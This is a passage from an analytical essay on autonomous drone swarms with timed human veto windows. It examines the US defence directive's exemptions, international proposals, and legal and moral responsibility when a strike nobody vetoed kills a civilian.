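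The exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles, which is also new, is the most open to abuse. As Scharre notes, it does not require the weapon to be intercepting an urgent or mass attack. Because the drones in a swarm are uncrewed vehicles, a commander could claim that a swarm was defending itself when it attacked an air-defence truck 20 kilometres ahead, or even a fuel truck that supplied such a vehicle.

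That reading would stretch "defending" to cover most attacks, and other parts of the directive count against it. Buyers must record why a weapon does not need review, both before development and before fielding. Commanders need approval to use an exempt weapon outside its exemption. Still, restoring the missing condition in the update would be safer than relying on everyone to read the exemption narrowly.

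### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The directive's central requirement is that the design let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Scharre calls this phrase a centrepiece of the US position at the United Nations, and the department left it unchanged in 2023. The phrase sets no length for a veto window and no limit on how many engagements one person can supervise.

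The judgment can also come before the countdown. The officials who review a weapon consider how people plan its missions and how they use it. The department could decide that a commander who chose the area, the hour and the kinds of target had exercised enough judgment before launch. A swarm with a three-second veto window, or none, could then comply.

Such flexible wording makes sense because a ship's gun that has ten seconds to stop a missile needs a different rule from a drone circling over a road. Any single minimum veto window would be too long for the gun or too short for the drone. But the department could set different minimums for different uses. The directive already has the under secretary for research and engineering oversee "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability" for autonomous functions. A required catch rate, measured under the heaviest load the swarm can produce, could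 be one of those thresholds.

Elsewhere the 2023 text is less strict than the old one. The old text required testing to "ensure" that a weapon works as expected, while the new one requires it to "provide sufficient confidence", which Scharre calls a softer requirement. The 2023 text also adds a definition of minimising failures as keeping unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still completing the mission. This is realistic, since any weapon that fires can make mistakes, but the public text does not give the acceptable level for a swarm.

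### Displays and lost links

The two versions differ on several points that matter for a veto.

| Subject | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Display | Trained operators must readily understand it | The same, for example by showing which actions the operator and the system will each perform |
| Feedback on the system's status | "Traceable" | "Transparent" |
| Data and technology | No matching rule | The relevant staff must be able to audit and explain them |
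| Semi-autonomous drone loses its link | It must not choose new targets | No separate rule |
| Engagement cannot go as intended | End it or ask the operator; covers timing | The same, but also covers area and other limits |

The new wording on displays is useful for a timed veto because the main risk is that operators forget what happens if they do nothing. A screen that showed only "target found, 30 seconds" would not make clear that the drone attacks when the time runs out. The officer who ordered Patriot launchers to ready in 2003 had the same kind of misunderstanding about what the computer would do next. But the rule does not require the display to show a picture of the target or any evidence against the label.

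Operators must also have clear procedures to switch functions on and off. One button that stops the whole swarm might satisfy this requirement, even if the operator could not veto an individual drone's strike.

Under the 2012 text, a semi-autonomous drone that lost contact could not start attacking targets that no authorised person had selected. The 2023 text drops this lost-link rule, but a drone designed to make such attacks has an autonomous mode, so it loses its exemption as a semi-autonomous weapon. The design, previously prohibited, is now allowed if senior officials approve or another exemption applies.

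Neither version has a specific lost-link rule for a swarm that chooses its own targets. The closest rule requires the weapon to end an engagement, or ask for further input, when it cannot complete the engagement as people intended. The 2023 text extends this to geographical and "other relevant environmental and operational constraints". A commander could list a working veto link as one of those constraints, and a drone that lost the link would then have to break off or ask for instructions.

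A swarm that attacks after losing its link may also not count as operator-supervised. Operators of a supervised weapon must be able to end engagements even when the system fails, and the directive's list of causes of failure includes jamming and "communications degradation". If jamming removes the veto and the drones attack anyway, the operator cannot end the engagement. On this reading, even a defensive swarm would lose its exemption unless it stopped when the link failed. Under the directive, the loss of an intended function is a failure, and the veto is one of the system's intended functions. This would answer a manufacturer who argued that a drone which continues as designed has not failed.

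### The pressure to field weapons faster

The Trump administration argues that caution also carries risks. The memorandum blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" and warns that rivals are deploying autonomous technology with little regard for human oversight. If an enemy's swarms are ready first, American troops could die while officials hold a second round of reviews. Drone software also changes much faster than a traditional weapon does, and every substantial change can trigger another review.

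The slowness of senior review is a fair complaint, but not a strong argument for a timed veto. A swarm that waits for consent needs no senior review, so developers can already avoid the delay by building one. The review slows down only weapons that select targets themselves, and the deputy secretary can waive it in an emergency. The Pentagon could speed up decisions by hiring more testers and setting deadlines for reviewers, without weakening the checks.

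The memorandum could also limit manufacturers. It tells agencies to ensure that no company can disable, or block the use of, AI on which the armed forces depend. It also orders an end to contracts with companies that repeatedly restrict government use, according to Nguyen and Horowitz of the Council on Foreign Relations. A drone maker could still sell a swarm with a 30-second veto window. But it probably could not keep a remote lock that stopped the military from shortening the window, so any lasting minimum would have to come from the government.

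A new Autonomous Warfare Command will add to the demand for speed. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced it on 30 September 2026 in a speech at the Marine Corps base in Quantico, Virginia (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). A four-star officer, the highest rank in normal use, will lead it. The command is meant to deal with a buying system that cannot keep up with technology, according to Oliverio (2026, *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*). Each of the armed services will set up its own branch of the command (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*).

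The command is still taking shape. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes guidance from the leaders of Project Agincourt, the effort behind the command, issued two months after Hegseth's proposal. Creating a command does not change Directive 3000.09. The command could improve reviews by bringing together people who know how swarms behave, or it could become a powerful customer that pushes for waivers.

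Congress could set its own limits. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports a step in that direction, but the panel's approval alone does not make the rules law. A minimum veto window set by statute would be harder to remove than one set by the directive, which is internal policy that the Pentagon can rewrite without a vote in Congress.

### What the UN talks and the Red Cross propose

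Governments discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. In 2023 the treaty's group of government experts agreed that states should, when necessary, limit a weapon's types of target and the duration, area and scale of its operation, and that they should train its operators. A limit on scale could help a veto operator, because a smaller swarm sends fewer announcements at once. But the experts did not set a minimum time for a person to intervene.

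By 2025 the group's drafts called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The phrase combines "judgment", the American term, with "control", which many other governments prefer. Like the US phrase, it does not specify how much time a person needs. The group's work was due to go to a review conference in Geneva in November 2026, and the wording may have changed before then. The group works by consensus, so a single government can block a text. A new treaty would bind only the states that joined it.

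Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross has recommended stricter rules, including a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and on those whose effects nobody can adequately predict. A swarm that targets soldiers would be banned even if it had a veto window. For other autonomous weapons, the committee wants limits on targets, time and place, along with effective human supervision and "timely" intervention. Operators would therefore need time to intervene, but the committee doesn't specify how much. A 30-second window might be timely if the swarm announces one truck, but if it announces 20 and the operator can review only three, the window is hardly timely for the other 17.

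Viteznik proposes that US law require a veto window of at least five seconds, but this minimum applies to each engagement separately. A swarm could comply by announcing 20 attacks at once with a five-second window for each. All 20 windows would close before an operator who needs ten seconds per review had finished the first.

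## Who is responsible for a strike that nobody vetoed?

Suppose one of the 20 announcements in the burst is labelled "armoured vehicle" but shows a tractor, and the strike kills the farmer driving it. Who is to blame depends on why no veto reached the drone in time.

| What the operator did | What they knew | What they could have done | What they were bound to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saw the tractor and stayed silent | The target was civilian | Veto in time | Veto |
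| Looked, and took it for a tank | Nothing seemed wrong | Perhaps recognise it | Look with reasonable care |
| Never opened the announcement | Some strikes were going ahead unreviewed | Open it by leaving another unopened | Keep reviewing, and report the overload |
| Vetoed too late | The target was civilian | Depends on the cause of the delay | Veto at once |

The operator who recognised the tractor has the least excuse. Additional Protocol I required them to cancel the attack, which they could have done by pressing a button. They may have kept quiet for fear of annoying the commander, but that would not excuse them.

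An operator who mistook a tractor for a tank may have done nothing wrong, since even careful people miss some errors. But another operator might suspect that the target is a tractor and still let the countdown run. Lawyers disagree about how to treat someone who knowingly takes that risk.

The operator who never opened the announcement was busy with three other announcements. That excuse is weaker if the station has a button that stops the whole swarm, because the operator could have used it to halt every strike that nobody had checked. But a commander who sends 20 drones with one operator presumably does not want the operator to stop every burst of strikes, and may have ordered them not to.

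A late veto may be the operator's fault, if they hesitated after recognising that the target was a tractor. Or the countdown on the screen may have ignored the radio delay, in which case the designer made the mistake.

### When failing to act is a crime

Treaties define war crimes with verbs such as "launching" or "directing" an attack, and an operator who stays silent does neither. Most national legal systems nevertheless accept "commission by omission", as the legal researcher Marta Bo explains in *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022). Under this doctrine, someone with a legal duty to prevent a harm can be guilty of causing it by doing nothing. Opinio Juris' *A Word on Criminal Omission and its Prominence in International Criminal Law* (2022) gives the example of a mother who lets her child starve.

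Countries differ on where a duty to act comes from, as two codes in the University of Nottingham's *Omission* collection show. Under the Swiss code, the duty can arise from the law, a contract, a risk that people voluntarily share, or the creation of a danger. Fiji's code is narrower and counts an omission only if the law creating the offence covers omissions, explicitly or by implication.

Article 86 of Additional Protocol I (1977) requires states to act against breaches that result from "a failure to act when under a duty to do so". The Rome Statute, the treaty that governs the International Criminal Court (ICC), has no such general clause. Banyal (2021), in *Revisiting Omission Liability at the ICC*, cites the legal scholar Kai Ambos, who explains that the statute's negotiators could not agree on one. Scholars still dispute whether the ICC can convict someone for an omission outside the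 special rule for commanders, so failing to veto a strike might be a crime before a national court but not before the ICC.

Even where people can be held responsible for failing to act, they must have been able to act. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2020), Bo argues that it is fair to blame someone only if they had a clear duty to stop the weapon and the ability, not just the formal authority, to affect what it did.

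In the burst, the operator could stop any one of the 20 strikes but could not check all of them. The operator can therefore have a duty to review as many as possible in a sensible order, but not a duty to catch every error, even if a commander orders it.

### Knowledge, intent and recklessness

Article 30 of the Rome Statute, reproduced in the University of Minnesota's *General Principles of Criminal Law*, requires "intent and knowledge" unless the statute provides otherwise. A person intends a consequence if they mean to cause it or are aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". Under Article 32, a mistake of fact excludes responsibility if it negates the required mental element.

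The operator who recognised the tractor and stayed silent could meet this test, if the court accepts omissions as grounds for liability. The operator who honestly mistook the tractor for a tank could not. The operator who never opened the announcement probably could not either, because they did not know that this target was a tractor. The operator who vetoed late would not meet the test, because they were trying to prevent the death.

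The dispute over recklessness concerns the operator who suspected the target was a tractor but let the strike proceed. In many legal systems, foreseeing a harm and accepting the risk counts as a form of intent, called *dolus eventualis*. The ICC has read Article 30 of the Rome Statute more strictly. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) reports that in the Katanga case the court declined to hold people liable for merely foreseeing and accepting a risk. Additional Protocol I, by contrast, punishes attacks on civilians made "wilfully", which the Red Cross commentary on the treaty interprets to include recklessness.

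Arguably, the Rome Statute should be read more broadly. Its crime of attacking civilians has its own mental requirement, "intentionally", so a court could hold that Article 30's stricter definition does not apply. Otherwise an operator could knowingly risk killing a farmer and escape conviction because they were only fairly sure he was a farmer. However, Article 22 requires the court to construe crimes strictly and resolve ambiguity in favour of the accused. Soldiers also take some risk of error in almost every attack, so a loose standard could turn ordinary mistakes into war crimes. Given Article 22, an amendment or national legislation would be a fairer way to punish unreasonable risks than reinterpreting "intentionally".

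A lower standard would still exclude many cases. The Asser Institute's *Autonomous weapons and the responsibility gap in the ICC Statute* summarises Bo's argument that people working with machines would often not meet even the *dolus eventualis* test, which requires foreseeing and accepting a risk, because automation changes how they perceive risk. Someone who trusts the label on the screen, for example, may not see any risk.

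A military can punish people for an act that is not a war crime. In 2015 the crew of a US gunship mistook a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, for a Taliban position and attacked it, killing 42 people. The US military disciplined 16 people but brought no criminal charges, because it found that nobody had meant to hit a hospital.

### The commander who chose the window

Article 28 makes military commanders responsible for crimes by forces under their effective control. It applies if the commander knew or should have known of the crimes and did not take "all necessary and reasonable measures" to prevent, punish or report them. It seems well suited to a commander who gave one operator 20 countdowns to monitor.

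*A Weapon is No Subordinate* (Spadaro, 2023) argues that Article 28 often will not apply. A drone cannot be the subordinate, since a commander cannot discipline it or send it to court. The operator is a subordinate, but Article 28 requires that the subordinate committed a crime, including its mental element. An operator who never opened the announcement probably committed no such crime. A commander who overloads an operator may therefore remove the operator's guilt and so avoid liability under Article 28.

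Spadaro also discusses the opposing view of Buchan and Tsagourias, who think that a weapon can fill the subordinate's role and that the wrongful act is enough without a guilty mind. She replies that commanders can withdraw or limit any weapon, yet nobody calls a missile a subordinate for that reason. Her reading fits the text better, because Article 28 refers to "crimes" committed by "forces". She adds that one malfunction puts commanders on notice, and that they may then have to stand the system down until it is fixed.

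A commander can also be held responsible outside Article 28, because launching a swarm is an act and the commander who orders it has a duty to verify the targets. Quéguiner (2006) writes in *Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities* that a commander may attack only when convinced, based on all the available information, that the target is military. But breaching this duty is not in itself an international crime, so prosecutors would still have to prove intent.

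They might try to do so with arithmetic. If each announcement has an independent 10 per cent chance of being wrong, there is an 83 per cent chance that at least one of the 17 unreviewed strikes is wrong. Over ten such bursts, the chance that all 170 strikes are correct is far below one in a million. If the wrong targets are mostly farmers, a commander who knows these figures is practically certain to kill some of them.

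It is unclear whether that counts as knowledge under Article 30. The commander would know that some strikes would hit civilians but not which strikes, and a court might require knowledge about a particular attack. An army that treats many strikes as one attack, to help justify the civilian harm, would weaken this defence, because the commander can be more certain that an attack includes a strike that hits civilians when it contains more strikes.

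### Designers and the state

Designers decide whether the screen shows a picture, whether the countdown allows for radio delay, and what the drone does if the radio link fails. Writing about intelligence work, Quéguiner argues that everyone in the chain of decisions carries their own liability, so an intelligence service is responsible for unreliable information and a commander for misusing reliable information. By the same reasoning, a company would bear much of the blame for the farmer's death if it hid the swarm's error rate, but much less if it warned the army that a single operator could review only three announcements.

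Convicting a designer of a war crime is harder. Spadaro notes that prosecutors would have to connect the designer's work to an armed conflict, show that it caused the crime and prove the designer's state of mind. Much of the programming may happen years before the war.

A state can be responsible for a strike even if no individual is found guilty. According to SIPRI (2022), a peace research institute in Stockholm, a state is responsible for an act or omission that breaches its obligations and is legally attributable to it. Fault does not have to be proved unless the particular obligation requires it. The state therefore cannot escape responsibility by showing that the commander, the operator and the programmer each contributed only a little.

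If the army took every feasible precaution and still mistook the tractor for a tank, it may have acted lawfully. But the army would struggle to show that it had done everything feasible if it could have waited for 20 reviews and chose to allow only three. Failure to take feasible precautions may be the strongest legal claim the farmer's family has, but it can be hard to enforce because courts in one country generally refuse to judge another state's military acts.

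### Sparrow's responsibility gap

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that autonomous weapons leave nobody who can fairly answer for a wrongful death. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Fighting a war justly requires that someone can fairly be held responsible for wrongful deaths.
2. The programmers cannot be, because a truly autonomous weapon makes choices that they could neither predict nor control.
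3. The commander cannot be, for the same reason.
4. The machine cannot be, because responsibility requires the possibility of punishment, and a machine cannot suffer.
5. It is therefore wrong to use such weapons.

A veto operator who saw the tractor and stayed silent can fill the gap in this list. But when nobody opened the announcement, the operator had no fair chance to prevent the death, so there is still no one to hold responsible.

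The claim about commanders is the weakest step. Commanders cannot predict which strike will be wrong, but they can estimate how many will be, and they choose the veto window and the size of the swarm. An artillery officer cannot predict which shell will stray either, but is still responsible for firing near a village. Sparrow considers the reply that commanders accept the risk of error, and objects that holding them responsible on that basis becomes less fair as the weapon makes more of the choices itself. That objection is persuasive if the swarm does something nobody could have imagined, but mistaking farm vehicles for armoured ones is a familiar error that anyone can test for.

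One can also question Sparrow's starting point, since wars include fatal accidents for which nobody is to blame, yet few people conclude from this that war is always unjust. He could answer that an army should not deliberately adopt a weapon that makes such deaths routine. That is a good answer, but it implies that whoever adopted the weapon is to blame.

### Tracking and tracing

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set two conditions for human control, neither of which requires a person to press a button. "Tracking" means that the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that matter to those reasons. "Tracing" means that at least one person involved in its design or use understands what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

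One can test tracking by changing the facts and checking whether the outcome changes. If the "tank" is really a tractor, an operator who reviews the strike will usually notice and stop it. An unreviewed strike goes ahead unless the software detects the error, so the veto adds nothing to tracking in that case. Tracing fails if nobody understands enough to answer for the result, even if each person knows something. This happens if the operator does not understand the classifier, the commander has never seen its error rate and the engineers did not know about the 30-second window.

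A swarm that ignores a tenth of all tractors tracks human reasons better than one that ignores half, but the conditions don't specify how responsive a system must be. Tracing can also lead to the wrong person. An operator might understand the swarm perfectly, know they will be blamed and still be unable to review more than three announcements. Any test of control must therefore also check whether that person had the power and time to change the outcome.

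### The operator as a crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the nearest human operator of a complex automated system can take the moral and legal blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. A person who had the chance to veto a strike could be blamed in this way.

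One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. When a panel light went out, operators believed a valve had closed, but the light showed only that the control system had signaled it to close. Many accounts blamed human error. A veto button that lights up when pressed, whether or not the drone has received the signal, could mislead an operator in the same way.

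Elish's account explains why an army might like having a veto operator even if the operator stops few wrong strikes. After the farmer's death, officials could say that a trained human had been supervising the attack. The Army board that recommended reprimanding a Patriot officer in 2003 may have done something similar, if Hawley's view of the case is right. But Elish's account doesn't clear every operator. Someone who recognised the tractor and stayed silent deserves the blame, however badly the rest of the system worked.

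### Does taking the job mean accepting the blame?

Defenders of the veto can reply that operators volunteered or accepted an order, trained for the role and understand that silence lets the drone attack. A lifeguard who agrees to watch a pool cannot excuse a drowning by saying that they did nothing. Under Swiss law, a contract can likewise create a duty to act.

An operator can be responsible for failing to veto a strike, and "the machine did it" is no excuse. But they may not be responsible for every strike they fail to veto. A lifeguard who agrees to watch one pool has not agreed to answer for 20, and could not see every swimmer in 20 pools even after signing an agreement to watch them all. Soldiers may also be punished for refusing a post, so their acceptance counts for less than a civilian's.

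An operator who accepts the role has a duty to speak up. One who knows that most strike announcements expire unopened, but reports every mission as fully supervised, helps keep a dangerous scheme running. If the operator reports the problem and the commander changes nothing, responsibility moves to the commander.

### How people assign blame

The best evidence on public blame comes from research on cars. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) gave people hypothetical cases in which a car killed a pedestrian while a human and a machine shared control. When only one made a mistake, people blamed that one more, whether it was the human or the machine. When both made mistakes, people blamed the machine less than the human.

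When a veto operator misses a tractor that the software mislabelled, both have made an error, as in the study's shared-error cases. The result suggests that the public would blame the software too little, which fits Elish's concern. But the participants were judging drivers in short stories, and people may judge soldiers differently. The study also doesn't show how people would judge an operator who never had time to look.

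Soldiers may see the machine differently from the public. Spadaro cites a study in which staff at the Dutch defence ministry attributed more agency to an autonomous weapon than to a drone with a human operator. They might therefore blame the weapon more, though the finding is about agency, not blame. No published experiment appears to have tested how people judge the operator of a timed veto.

### When no human had control

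Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues that existing law is hardest to enforce when human control is absent. Once jamming cuts a drone's link, only decisions made before launch can support a claim against its operators. The operators chose a category of target but never saw the actual one. Courts applying international criminal law look for intent tied to a specific attack, so he thinks they are unlikely to convict a commander whose drone kills unforeseeably while nobody is watching. He asks who intended the three deaths at the Zaporizhzhia petrol station.

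He wants a treaty that places enforceable duties on states that field unpredictable weapons and makes the companies that build them liable. He criticises the government experts' 2026 draft because it assigns no responsibility to those companies. Others argue that commanders are already responsible for any weapon they launch and for the precautions they took beforehand.

Both sides have a point about Zaporizhzhia. The lost link does not excuse the decision to attack a petrol station, but that decision alone does not prove that the planners intended to kill the people there or were virtually certain the attack would kill them. New duties for states would help most if they came with inspections or compensation, because states are already responsible in principle for unlawful strikes.

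His argument also applies when nobody opens the announcement. The radio may work and an operator may be at the screen, but no human has seen the target. A rule that applies only when the link fails would not cover this case.

### Records that would allow a fair judgement

An investigator needs to reconstruct what the operator could see and do, and also what the commander knew before launch.

| Record | What it helps to establish |
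|---|---|
| The picture and label exactly as the operator saw them | Whether a careful person would have recognised the tractor |
| When the operator opened and closed every announcement | Whether they looked, and what else filled the window |
| When they pressed the veto, when the drone received it and when the drone committed | Why a veto came too late |
| Who set the window, swarm size and number of operators | Who created the workload |
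| Test results, earlier mistakes and operators' complaints | Whether the commander or manufacturer had warning |

All the clocks must agree to within a fraction of a second, or nobody can tell whether a veto was sent too late or was sent in time and delayed by the radio link. The swarm should also send its pictures and decisions to a recorder before each strike, since a one-way drone destroys its memory when it hits.

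If a swarm strikes a tractor it mistook for a tank, investigators cannot tell from even a perfect log whether the operator recognised the tractor and stayed silent, or looked carefully and also saw a tank. Recorded conversations and prompt interviews might help, although people who fear prosecution may not be candid. A button marked "checked, no objection" would record a judgement, but an operator could press it without thinking. If the drone had to wait for the operator to press it, the veto window would be replaced by management by consent.

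Someone also has to use the records to investigate. Miller (2021), in *Command Responsibility*, bases a model of human control on commanders' duties, including investigating a weapon's unexpected actions. A commander who chose the 30-second window should not lead that investigation, because the window may turn out to be the cause. Oxford Political Review's *Who Is to Blame for the Doings of the Death Machine?* (2026) warns that opaque systems can leave victims without a remedy because nobody can establish who decided to kill. The army should therefore preserve the logs automatically after every suspected wrong strike and give them to an investigator outside the chain of command, who can tell the farmer's family whether anyone looked at the picture.
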